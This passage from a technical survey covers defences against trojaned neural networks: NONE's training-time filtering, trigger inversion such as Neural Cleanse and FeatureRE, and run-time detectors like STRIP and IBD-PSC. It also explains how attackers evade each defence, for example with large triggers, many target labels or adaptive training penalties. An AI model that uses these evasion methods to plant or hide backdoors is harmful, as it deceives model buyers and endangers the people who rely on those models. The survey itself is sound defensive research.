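1. The defender trains the network in the ordinary way.
2. The defender runs every training image through it and records the sum that reaches each neuron's activation function.
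3. A neuron counts as suspicious if its sum is positive (or zero) on at least 95% of the images.
4. For each suspicious neuron, the defender splits the recorded sums into a lower and an upper group, choosing the cut that makes the groups compact and far apart.
5. The defender treats the lower group as normal and discards every image in the upper group that lies at least three standard deviations from the lower group's average.
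6. The defender gives the suspicious neurons new starting weights, continues training on the remaining images and repeats the process.

Suppose five images produce sums of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 6.0 and 6.5 in a suspicious neuron. The algorithm tries every cut and, for each one, divides the spread within the two groups by the distance between their averages. A cut between 1.5 and 6.0 gives a ratio of 0.09, while every other cut gives more than 0.5. The lower group averages 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the image with a sum of 6.0 is about 12 standard deviations above that average. The defender discards this image and the one with 6.5.

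Wang, Ding and colleagues also rank the neurons in each layer by how often their sums are positive. They reset only the top 3% and use the top 10% to look for poisoned images. When they used the top 30%, the attack success rate of a label-specific attack rose from 1.04% to 41.07%. They attribute the rise to noise from neurons unconnected with the trojan.

A defender who keeps training the same network has to both discard the poisoned images and reset neurons. Discarding the images does not undo what the network has already learned from them, and if the defender only reset the neurons, the network could learn the trojan again from the same images. Activation clustering and spectral signatures avoid the need for a reset by retraining from scratch, which takes longer. On CIFAR-10, NONE lengthened training by 8.6%, compared with 53.9% for activation clustering.

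### What the 95% test measures

The theory attributes linear behaviour to triggered inputs, but the test in step 3 runs over the whole training set, which is mostly clean. Let r be the poisoning rate and c the share of clean images on which a neuron's sum is positive. Even if the sum is positive on every triggered image, the neuron passes the test only if

r + (1 − r) × c ≥ 0.95.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, c must be at least 94.7%. A neuron that responded only to the trigger would be positive on 5% of the images, so the test meant to find trojan neurons would miss it. Yet Wang, Ding and colleagues supported their theory with an experiment that showed roughly this behavior. The sums reaching the trojan neurons clustered above zero only when the trigger was present.

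So the test selects neurons that are positive on almost every input, whether or not they are related to a trojan. NONE may instead work because a neuron that is always positive never cuts a signal off at zero, so a strong response to the trigger in an earlier layer can remain visible in it. Wang, Ding and colleagues found much higher values for triggered images than for clean ones in several networks and layers, and step 5 selects images by this difference. On this reading, NONE is an outlier filter that checks one neuron at a time, and is closer to spectral signatures than to the theorem.

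Two other results fit this explanation. When they chose neurons differently, based on the gap between images that the network classifies with high and low confidence, the ASR stayed between 0.99% and 1.14%. NONE also worked against four triggers other than the usual patches, including a warp and a blended image, with an average ASR of 0.98%, although the theorem doesn't cover warps or blends. Neither result rules out a role for linearity. A direct test would compare neurons chosen by the 95% rule with neurons chosen at random.

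### How well NONE works

*Training with More Confidence* compares NONE with four other defences in 28 combinations of attack, dataset and network. The attacks include patches with one target label, label-specific patches, and poisoned images that keep their correct labels. The images are handwritten digits, German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and photographs from ImageNet. A fifth dataset, TrojAI, is used only in the tests on natural trojans. NONE lowered the average ASR from 93.34% to 1.91%, but results differed greatly between networks. The last three columns of the table show results for one attack, a patch with a single target label on CIFAR-10, for ResNet18 and for Network in Network (NiN), an older design.

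| Defence | Average ASR, 28 tests | ASR, ResNet18 | ASR, NiN | BA, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None applied | 93.34% | 100% | 100% | 94.10% |
| DP-SGD | 30.32% | 99.99% | 93.01% | 52.29% |
| NAD (repairs the finished network) | 34.08% | 1.28% | 52.97% | 88.74% |
| Activation clustering | 45.45% | 57.43% | 100% | 89.57% |
| ABL | 68.60% | 1.66% | 100% | 92.40% |
| NONE | 1.91% | 1.07% | 2.32% | 93.62% |

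ABL has the worst average of the five defences, 68.60%, but is almost as good as NONE on ResNet18 here. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023) also got good results with ABL on ResNet18 in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*. After they added a fine-tuning stage, its ASR was between 0.26% and 1.74% against three attacks. ABL's poor average therefore depends heavily on the older networks and the label-specific attacks. Wang, Ding and colleagues ran all the competing methods with their default settings, which may not suit every network.

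The average for DP-SGD, by contrast, overstates how well it works. DP-SGD did little against the CIFAR-10 patch and reduced accuracy by more than 40 points. It did better against label-specific attacks, but these succeed only if the network recognises the original class, so a large loss of accuracy also lowers their ASR.

NONE's lead was also smaller against DBD. DBD first learns representations without labels, which delays any link between the trigger and the target label. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, Wang, Ding and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.95% to 1.96% for DBD and 0.69% to 2.14% for NONE. DBD took six times as long and was less accurate on clean images. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue found that DBD fails when the poisoned images form a cluster even without labels.

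NONE was a very accurate filter on CIFAR-10. Across three networks and two attacks, at least 98.8% of the images it discarded were poisoned (its precision), and it discarded at least 99.2% of the poisoned images (its recall). Lowering the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.5% raised the ASR only from 1.07% to 2.52%. But the attack by Feng, Pu and colleagues works at a rate fifty times lower than 0.5%, where the handful of images a filter misses could be all the poisoned ones.

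A defender doesn't know whether the data is poisoned, so the accuracy lost on clean data matters as much as the ASR. When Wang, Ding and colleagues applied NONE to nine networks trained on clean data, accuracy fell by about two percentage points on average. The loss was only 0.02 to 0.59 points on traffic signs but 4.2 to 5.4 points on the ImageNet photographs. NONE's own developers reported these results without error bars, so small differences between defences are weak evidence that one is better.

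### Large triggers, natural trojans and adaptive attacks

On 32×32 images, NONE becomes less effective as the trigger grows. The ASR was 5.18% with a 9×9 patch, 32.27% with a 15×15 patch and 99.82% with a 20×20 patch, which is about as high as without a defence. *Training with More Confidence* attributes this to large triggers being easier to learn. But the undefended network learned triggers of every size almost perfectly, with an ASR of at least 99.98%, so ease of learning doesn't explain why NONE missed only the large ones. Wang, Ding and colleagues consider large patches impractical because an administrator would notice them. This is plausible if somebody looks at the data, since a 20×20 patch covers 39% of the image, but few people inspect every image in a large scraped collection.

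NONE is also much weaker against natural trojans, which networks learn from clean data. In four networks, it lowered the ASR from 54–88% to 34–57%, and it cost one of them, a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, nine points of accuracy. DP-SGD, NAD, activation clustering, ABL and DBD hardly helped. In the two CIFAR-10 networks, they left an average ASR of 75% to 80%, about the same as with no defence. Most of these methods are designed to find planted examples or limit their effect, and clean data has none. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also tried activation clustering on clean image sets and on sets that included some images with natural triggers, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

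The appendix to NONE tests an adaptive attacker who trains the network and so has more power than a data poisoner. The attacker adds a penalty, α Σ(I(x) − I(x̃))², where I(x) and I(x̃) are a layer's values for a clean image and its triggered version, and the sum runs over the layers. The penalty pushes the network to process both images alike until late in the computation, which removes the difference that NONE uses. The defender then receives the network with its training data and applies NONE. After the defence, the attack success rate was 67.89% with the weakest penalty and 94.92% with the strongest.

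Wang, Ding and colleagues argue that an attacker who can only poison data would find it hard to evade NONE, because the defender runs the training. In 2018, Chen and colleagues similarly saw no obvious way around activation clustering. A year later, hidden-trigger images, which need no control over training, evaded another defense, spectral signatures. NONE lowered the hidden-trigger attack's success rate from 82% to 4%, but that attack predates NONE. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't replace testing NONE against poisoned images designed to evade it.

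### Using the suspicious images instead of deleting them

Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue argue that filtering alone is usually not enough, because a few missed images can still plant a trojan. Their method needs to find only some of the poisoned images. It uses an existing detector to pick out the most suspicious 5% of the training set and guesses each image's true label. If the guess differs from the given label, the defender puts a small black square on the image and relabels it with the guess. The network then learns a second, harmless trojan in which the square overrides the attacker's trigger, and the defender adds the square to every input after deployment. In the developers' own tests on a ResNet-18 with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rate was 0.93% for a patch trigger and 0.29% for a blended-image trigger, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

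Older filters remain in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies one of them, spectral signatures, to models trained on program code. All of the attacks in the paper reached an attack success rate of 100%, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

### Why these methods don't help the buyer of a trained model

The buyer of a finished sign classifier cannot use these methods on it, because its training is over. Deleting poisoned examples protects only networks trained afterwards, and the purchased network already has the trojan in its weights. If the buyer asked for the training set, a dishonest vendor could hand over a clean one.

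A buyer with a trustworthy dataset could train a new network and would have little reason to buy one. NONE can also reset neurons in an existing network, and its adaptive test is close to the buyer's situation. In that test, the network still gave most triggered images the target label, even though the training data was available. The attacker had prepared specifically for NONE, so an ordinary trojan in a purchased network might be easier to remove. But a buyer who has only the weights and a few clean images has to examine the network itself.

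## Searching the input space of a finished model for a trigger

A buyer who has only the weights and a few clean images can estimate how much of an image must change before the network gives it a particular label. A small patch trigger keeps every image close to the trojan region, while a label without a trigger should be much harder to reach. A label is therefore suspect if the buyer can reach it from every input by changing only a few values. Researchers call the search for such a change trigger inversion. It works against both data poisoners and dishonest vendors because it examines only the network.

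Wang, Yao and colleagues argue in *Neural Cleanse* that if a trigger always makes a network give the same label, whatever the image, then the smallest change with that effect cannot be larger than the trigger, because the trigger is itself such a change. They also assume that reaching any other label takes a much larger change. Trigger inversion mostly goes wrong where this assumption fails, either because the trigger is large or because a clean label is also easy to reach.

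### How Neural Cleanse searches

For each label y, the defender looks for the mask m and pattern t that minimise

Σ ℓ(y, f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t)) + λ‖m‖₁,

where the sum runs over a set of clean images x. The network's output is f, and ℓ is the error, which is small when the network gives the stamped image the label y. The mask size ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily a large mask counts. An attacker's mask contains only zeros and ones, but the defender allows fractions so that the mask can change gradually. The search then runs as follows:

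1. The defender picks a label and a starting mask and pattern.
2. The defender stamps them on the clean images and computes the total above.
3. Using the weights, the defender works out how each entry of m and t should change to lower the total, and takes a small step in that direction.
4. The defender repeats this many times, adjusting λ so that the mask shrinks while more than 99% of the images still get the label.
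5. After doing the same for every other label, the defender compares the mask sizes.

The search time grows with the number of labels. Wang, Yao and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label for a network that recognises 1,283 faces, or 5.2 hours in total. They cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing the search only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones.

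### Deciding whether a mask is unusually small

No fixed mask size separates clean labels from target labels, so Neural Cleanse compares the labels of one network with each other. Take ten labels with mask sizes of 95, 102, 88, 110, 97, 105, 92, 99, 101 and 14. The median is 98. The distances from it, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10, 12 and 84, and the median of these distances, the median absolute deviation, is 5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The result is 7.4. The last label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this number:

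84 / 7.4 ≈ 11.3.

The threshold is 2, and only unusually small masks count, so the defender flags only this label. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the index would be only about 2.9, because the one small mask lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six trojaned networks and their clean counterparts. They had poisoned four of the trojaned networks themselves, using white squares on images of digits, traffic signs and faces. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier attack, which uses a trigger computed to excite chosen neurons. Every trojaned network had a label with an index above 3, and no clean network had one above 2.

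However, the test also flagged 23 clean labels in the trojaned network with 1,283 faces. If clean mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them, or 29 labels in a network of that size, would fall below the threshold by chance. The clean version of the same network had no flagged labels, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide.

The recovered pattern can differ from the attacker's. For the white squares, it appeared in the right place but was smaller. A 4×4 square has a mask size of 16, but the recovered pattern's size was 12.0 on digits and 14.7 on traffic signs. In one of the networks with a computed trigger, the original had a size of 3,481, while the recovered one measured 311 and was elsewhere in the image. Both still worked on nearly every image.

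### Using the recovered trigger

A defender can use the recovered trigger to filter inputs. Wang, Yao and colleagues stamped it on clean images and selected the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly. The filter rejects any input that activates these neurons too strongly. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, it missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered inputs in the four networks whose triggers were white squares. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in the two networks with computed triggers, because the recovered triggers activated the neurons less strongly than the originals.

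The defender can also use the recovered trigger to retrain the network. The defender stamps it on a fifth of a sample of clean training images, keeps their correct labels and trains the network on the sample once. In all six networks, this lowered the ASR of the attacker's own trigger from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points. When Wang, Yao and colleagues retrained the networks on clean images alone, the ASR stayed above 93% in the four networks with white squares, so the large drop in those four depended on the recovered trigger.

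Neural Cleanse needs clean images for both the search and these uses. In *DeepInspect*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) instead reconstructed substitute images from the network's confidence scores. They then trained a generator, a second network that produces a trigger for any specified label, and ran a similar outlier test on the triggers' sizes. The method made no mistakes on their five trojaned networks or the clean counterparts. They describe it as black-box because it relies on confidence scores, but training a generator in the usual way requires gradients from the inspected network, which the customer of a hosted model would have to estimate from many queries.

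### Large triggers and many targets

An attacker can evade the outlier test by using a larger trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32×32-pixel traffic signs, and the index fell below 2 once the square exceeded 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The largest detectable trigger depends on how hard the clean labels are to reach. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the network that recognises 1,283 faces, but only 18% in the one that recognises ten digits. They argue that people notice large triggers, which is true of a white square but not of a slight change of colour across the whole image.

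The test also assumes that most labels are clean. Suppose the attacker in the ten-label example plants four more triggers, so the sizes 105, 92, 99 and 101 also become 14. The median is now 51, the median absolute deviation is 37, and every target label has an index of only 0.7. In the experiments, the test became unreliable well before half the labels were targets. For traffic signs, this happened when more than 8 of the 43 labels had a trigger.

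The comparison between labels failed in these tests, but the search still recovered the correct trigger for every target label. A cautious defender can therefore skip the comparison and retrain the network against all the recovered patterns. When all 43 labels had triggers, this lowered the average ASR to 2.83%. When nine white squares in different positions shared a target label, one search found only one of them, but three rounds of searching and retraining brought the ASR of all nine below 5%.

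A trigger that works only on stop signs takes longer to find, because the defender has to search every pair of original and target labels. With 43 labels, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. K-Arm, a later method, saves time by working on one label at a time and choosing the next according to how small its mask is and how fast the mask is shrinking. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the time saved as 62–99% compared with earlier scanners. The report covers a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020 and ran contests for trojan detectors.

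### How FeatureRE finds triggers without a fixed pattern

For triggers that no single mask and pattern can reproduce, such as a sunset effect or a warp, Wang, Mei and colleagues developed FeatureRE, which places the mask on the network's internal features instead of on pixels. They cut the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into a list of feature values a = A(x), and the second part, B, turns that list into a label. Although a sunset alters every photograph differently, the network has to recognise it as the same thing each time. Wang, Mei and colleagues therefore expect a few features to have nearly the same values in all triggered images. The feature lists with these values satisfy

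m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t,

which is the equation for a patch, except that m and t now refer to features.

Pixels have a fixed range, but features don't, so an unrestricted search could return values that no image produces. FeatureRE therefore also learns a transformation F that turns clean images into triggered ones. F is itself a neural network, of a type that takes in an image and returns another. The defender adjusts F and m to make B give the label under test, within three limits:

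- The transformed image must stay close to the original.
- The masked features must vary little from one transformed image to the next.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

Suppose, ignoring the last limit, that there are four features and three transformed images with the values (0.2, 5.1, 0.9, 3.0), (1.4, 4.9, 0.1, 3.1) and (0.7, 5.0, 2.2, 2.9). The second and fourth features barely vary, so they can form the mask, with 5.0 and 3.0 as the pattern. The defender sets these two features to 5.0 and 3.0 in clean images and runs B on the result. If more than 80% of the images get the label under test, FeatureRE reports a trojan. Since this threshold is fixed, the method doesn't depend on most labels being clean.

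Wang, Mei and colleagues support their theory with plots from six attacks, in which most triggered images lie at about the same height. But the height measures only the overall strength of the trojan-related features. Two features with values of 3 and 4 have an overall strength of 5, and so do two with values of 5 and 0. The plots are therefore consistent with the theory but don't show that each feature keeps its value.

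The detection results are stronger evidence that the method works. For each attack on CIFAR-10, Wang, Mei and colleagues tested 20 trojaned and 20 clean networks, so random guessing would be right half the time. The defender had ten clean images per class, or 100 in total, and detection accuracy fell markedly with fewer.

| Method | Patch | Colour filter | Warp (WaNet) | Trigger that varies with the input |
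|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 95% | 83% | 78% | 58% |
| DeepInspect | 95% | 60% | 73% | 55% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 50% | 73% | 55% |
| FeatureRE | 98% | 93% | 93% | 95% |

Across all tests, including smaller ones on digits and traffic signs, FeatureRE classified 93% of the networks correctly. K-Arm made no errors on patch triggers but classified all 20 networks with a colour-filter trigger as clean. The older methods ran with their default settings, but the results are as one would expect from methods that look for a small patch.

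FeatureRE can also disable the trojan by reversing the sign of the masked features whenever the network runs. This lowered the average ASR from 96.76% to 0.26% against the filter, the warp and the input-dependent trigger. The defender again used ten clean images per class, and accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 0.6 points.

An attacker who knows the method can train the network to mix trojan features with ordinary ones. When Wang, Mei and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, detection accuracy fell to 65%. The training also lowered the network's accuracy on clean inputs from 94.34% to 87.36%, but a buyer without a clean network for comparison might miss the drop.

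### Later methods

Much of the later work widens the range of triggers that a search can express. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, put the mask and pattern in a space that the defender learns during the search:

T(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t).

The function φ converts the image into another representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary formula for a patch. Other choices of φ let it describe colour filters, warps and reduced colour depth. Across eight attacks, the recovered triggers had an average ASR of 95.60%. The search therefore finds working triggers, but a defender also needs to know how often it finds them in clean networks. A flexible φ makes these false alarms more likely, so *UNICORN* also limits the mask size, the visible change and the influence of the image's other features.

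*BEAGLE* (2023) instead builds scanners from triggers extracted from captured attack images, arguing that scanning becomes ineffective when the defender doesn't know what kind of trigger to look for. This suits an organisation that has already been attacked, but a buyer inspecting a new network has no such images. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that Neural Cleanse and its extensions also have significant difficulty with composite triggers, which have several parts. In one such case, a model that answers questions about pictures misbehaves only if the picture and the question each contain a trigger. TIJO, a method from the TrojAI programme, searches for both triggers together. Reese and colleagues report that this raised the area under the curve from 0.6 to 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

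The outlier test can miss a target label when a low poisoning rate leaves only a weak signal, and it can wrongly flag a clean label that has very distinctive features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) addresses both problems by suppressing each label's ordinary features during the search. This makes clean labels hard to reach, but a target label remains easy to reach because the trigger still works.

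Other researchers have applied trigger inversion to models other than ordinary classifiers. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines CLIP models, which match images with text, after an outside provider has adapted them for a customer. The defender needs the weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which may be unrelated to the task. *InverTune* (2025) also recovers a mask and pattern from a model of this kind, usually within a few hundred steps, and uses them to repair the model. *CSO-LLM* (2026) recovers trigger phrases from language models.

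For image generators, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) states that recovering a candidate trigger doesn't by itself prove that a model has a trojan. It therefore adds separate tests, including one that compares the pictures the model generates with and without the candidate.

All these methods look for a change that the attacker could apply to many inputs, but a semantic trojan doesn't need one. The trainer instead adds a whole category of unrelated photographs to the target label, so that a sign classifier might label any picture of a certain bridge "speed limit". Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) tested K-Arm on such networks in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, K-Arm scored at most 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and 0 on a set of larger photographs.

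Researchers who compared the suspect network with reference networks they had trained themselves got scores of 0.86 to 1.00 with the best settings. But this method requires the clean training data and the vendor's training recipe, which a buyer rarely has. Under cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can also provably plant trojans that no feasible search will find.

Despite these gaps, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's contests, especially as the networks grew. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster but lost much of its effectiveness on large networks.

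### Natural trojans and what a recovered trigger proves

A working trigger shows that a network has a weakness, but the weakness may have come from clean training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* examined 56 networks from public repositories, of which 40 classify images, 14 handle text and two analyse program code. It found 315 natural trojans, with at least one in every network. In the image classifier VGG16, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network give the same label to 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs. A planted patch that the study shows for comparison covers 4.6%, so a defender who judged by size alone would find the natural trigger more suspicious.

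On the same networks, Neural Cleanse found 24 natural trojans, ABS found 53 and a third scanner found 65. All of these were patches, whereas the 315 include blends, styles and other kinds of trigger. Much of the gap therefore comes from the wider search. The total also depends on what counts as a trigger. One kind replaces half of the picture with half of a picture from another class. It worked on 99.95% of CIFAR-10 images on average, but a person might well give such a picture the other class's label too.

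A recovered warp that works on nearly every image is better evidence of an attack than a patch that does the same. In 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, the study's natural patches had an average attack success rate of 88.3%, but its warps reached only 31.5%, and it concludes that natural warping trojans don't occur.

How often a clean network looks trojaned also depends on how large a change the defender allows. FeatureRE wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks at its default limit on visible change, but three of 20 at a looser limit. If trojans are rare, even a rate of one in 20 can leave most flagged networks clean. Suppose ten of every 1,000 networks on a repository have planted trojans. At the rates FeatureRE achieved on CIFAR-10, a defender would flag about nine of those ten and about 50 clean networks, so about one flagged network in six would have a planted trojan.

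The study traces natural trojans mainly to the training data. Most triggers built to work on three networks still had an attack success rate above 70% on networks with different designs but the same training images. This suggests that a defender with similar data could train another network on it and try the recovered trigger there. If the trigger works on that network too, it is probably natural, though the study doesn't test this check.

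Ex-Ray, another method that Reese and colleagues describe, needs only the suspect network and clean images of both classes. Suppose a search has found a pattern that makes the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes, meaning that swapping their values between images of the two signs also swaps the network's classifications. It then finds the neurons that distinguish plain stop signs from stop signs with the pattern. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern probably imitates a real speed-limit sign, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17–41%. But an attacker could presumably build a trigger from the target label's own features, and Ex-Ray would probably classify it as natural.

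A recovered trigger is therefore not enough to show that a vendor planted a trojan. Its origin matters less to a buyer who only wants a safe sign classifier, because anyone with the weights and a few images can run the same search and print the trigger as a sticker. The study found that retraining against natural triggers reduces this danger. In one CIFAR-10 network, retraining lowered the attack success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.1% to 91.0%.

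## Detecting a triggered input at run time

A buyer who searches a sign classifier for a trigger and finds none, or finds one of uncertain origin, can still deploy the classifier and check every image it receives. A run-time detector computes a score for each image and rejects the image if the score crosses a threshold. When an attacker uses the trigger, the defender receives a working copy of it in the image, whereas a search has to reconstruct it from the network.

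The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs a detector rejects, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs it lets through. Moving the detection threshold lowers one and raises the other, so many papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which covers all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

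Each detector relies on some property that separates triggered inputs from clean ones, and it misses triggers that lack the property.

### Blending the input with clean images

A patch trigger that works on every image overrides whatever else is in the picture. *STRIP* (2019) turns this dominance into a test. The defender makes N copies of the input, lays a different clean image over each, and has the network classify the blends. If the network gives the nth blend the probabilities y₁, y₂ and so on for the possible labels, the entropy of that prediction is

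Hₙ = − Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ.

The entropy Hₙ is zero when the network is certain and largest when all labels are equally likely. The defender averages Hₙ over the N blends and rejects the input if the average is at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are three labels (stop, speed limit and warning) and two blends. For a clean stop sign, the network might return (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The entropies are 1.5 and 1, which average 1.25. With the sticker on the sign, the network might return (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) both times, for an average entropy of 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two inputs.

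*STRIP* describes the score as the randomness of the predicted labels, but the formula measures how uncertain the network's prediction is for each blend. If the blends of a clean image all got different labels, each with full certainty, the average entropy would be zero and the defender would reject the image. The method therefore depends on half-transparent mixtures of two clean pictures producing uncertain predictions.

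The defender can set the threshold using only clean images by fitting a normal distribution to their entropies and picking an acceptable false rejection rate (FRR). In one CIFAR-10 network, the clean entropies averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. An FRR of 1% put the threshold at 0.28, about 2.3 standard deviations below the average.

Each of the main tests used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. When the defence wrongly rejected 1% of clean images, it missed 0% of triggered images for two triggers on CIFAR-10, one on traffic signs and a heart shape on handwritten digits, but 1.85% for a small square on the digits. Ten blended copies of each input were enough for the traffic signs and added 6.1 milliseconds to a classification time of 4.6 milliseconds. The defender needs the network's confidence scores but not its weights.

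Blending is a poor test for triggers that it damages. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured an AUROC of 0.99 for STRIP against a patch on CIFAR-10, but only 0.48 against the slight warp of WaNet and 0.50 against ISSBA, which hides a different, nearly invisible pattern in each image. The trigger's position can also matter. *MISA* (2021) found that a trigger on the main part of a traffic sign can produce higher entropy than clean images do, which reverses the difference that the threshold depends on.

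STRIP is also unreliable against a trigger that works only on certain classes, such as stop signs. Such a trojan activates only when the input shows both the stop sign and the trigger, and an overlaid picture can hide the sign. In *STRIP*'s test of such a trojan, the entropies of clean and triggered inputs had different distributions, but a defender without triggered examples would not have known where to set the threshold.

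An attacker who trains the network can remove the difference in entropy. When *STRIP* tested this, the ASR stayed at 99.95%, but the entropies of clean images rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten labels, so a defender who checked them would have noticed. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) evaded this check too by making the entropies of clean and triggered images nearly identical to each other and to those from before the attack. However, the ASR was 95.16% instead of 99.97%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 percentage points.

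### Moving the suspicious region to other images

STRIP covers the whole input with other pictures. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, instead cut out the part of the input that matters most and try it on other pictures. A small trigger should take over those pictures too, whereas a piece of a real speed-limit sign should rarely do so. Their detector works as follows:

1. The defender uses the network's gradients to compute a heat map of the regions that led to the label, and keeps the regions above 15% of the map's maximum.
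2. The defender classifies segments of the image separately to find other labels it might contain, and subtracts the regions that support those labels.
3. The defender pastes what is left onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them get the suspicious label.
4. The defender fills the same region with random noise, pastes it onto the same images and records the network's average confidence.
5. The defender rejects the input if the count and the confidence are both high compared with those of clean inputs.

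The noise helps prevent false alarms. A region that covers most of a picture changes the picture's label by hiding what is underneath. Noise of the same shape would also lower the network's confidence, while noise the size of a sticker would hardly affect it.

Chou and colleagues tested their check on a face-recognition network with a computed trigger and on the *BadNets* sign detector with a flower trigger. It caught 365 of the 368 face images and 114 of the 134 sign images whose triggers fooled the network. The FRR was 0.3% for faces but 13.1% for signs, which they attribute to coarser heat maps in the sign detector. The check took about 2.5 seconds per image, which they consider acceptable for face recognition but possibly impractical for driving.

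A warp or a change of colour has no region to cut out. Chou and colleagues also expect difficulties with triggers in several separate pieces and triggers that fit only one image. Large triggers are hard to detect too, because a large region hides the test images whatever it contains. In tests by Chou and colleagues, partly transparent adversarial patches larger than about a third of the image could pass as clean and still succeed 90% of the time.

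In another experiment, only about 10% of the patches designed to fool the network without showing up on the heat map did both. This is weaker evidence about trojans than it seems, because the experiment used adversarial patches on a clean network, so the attacker could change only the patch. A malicious vendor can also change the network from which the defender computes the heat map.

### Brightening the image or amplifying the network

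In SCALE-UP, the detector that Guo and colleagues propose, the defender multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off anything above the maximum brightness. The score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

SPC(x) = (number of n in {3, 5, 7, 9, 11} for which C(n · x) = C(x)) / 5,

where C(x) is the label that the network gives to x. If four of the five copies keep their label, the score is 0.8. A high score is suspicious because earlier work had found that brightening a trigger doesn't weaken it and may strengthen it. The defender needs only labels. A few clean images of each class help, since some classes keep their labels under brightening better than others.

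Guo and colleagues support the idea with a theorem, but it describes a simplified model of a network and applies as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Their tests are better evidence. Without any clean images, SCALE-UP reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.97 against six attacks on CIFAR-10, including 0.92 against WaNet and 0.95 against ISSBA. It slowed classification by only about 5% when the network processed all the copies together.

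Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that the cut-off at maximum brightness causes errors in both directions. Any pixel brighter than a third of the maximum turns fully white at the first step, so a white sticker disappears when its surroundings turn white too. A clean picture of only black and white pixels doesn't change at all, so it keeps its label and looks triggered. They measured an FRR of 19% to 29% for SCALE-UP on clean CIFAR-10 images outside the target class.

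Their own detector, IBD-PSC, amplifies the network's parameters instead of the image, since parameters have no maximum. It uses batch normalisation layers, which bring a set of values to a standard scale, multiply them by a learned number γ and add another, β. The defender multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last layer, then in the last two, and so on, until the amplified network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. If this takes k layers, the defender makes five versions of the network, with k to k + 4 layers amplified. An input's score is the five versions' average confidence in the label the original network gave it. Clean images tend to lose their label under amplification and triggered images tend to keep it, so the defender rejects an input with a score above 0.9. The method requires access to the network's weights and a set of clean images, of which the tests used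 100.

Hou and colleagues report an AUROC of at least 0.94 against seven attacks on each of three image collections. They also prove, under assumptions about how the network's internal values are distributed, that amplifying a trojaned network enough makes it give any input the target label. Taken literally, this means IBD-PSC would mistake real speed-limit signs for triggered inputs, because their label would not change. In practice, how often this happens depends on the attack. For five of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC rejected fewer than 5% of the clean images in the target class, but for WaNet it rejected 69%.

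Attackers can weaken both methods if they control training. SCALE-UP relies on triggers still working when brightened, and when Guo and colleagues trained a network in which the trigger doesn't, the AUROC fell to 0.467. However, the new trigger was so sensitive that a defender could disable it by adding slight random noise. IBD-PSC relies on clean images losing their label under amplification. Hou and colleagues trained networks to prevent this, which had little effect when the trigger was a patch but lowered the AUROC to 0.82 in the worst case, when the trigger was a warp. They attribute the method's resilience to the defender's procedure for choosing layers, which usually selects different layers from those the attacker prepared.

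### Comparing kinds of corruption

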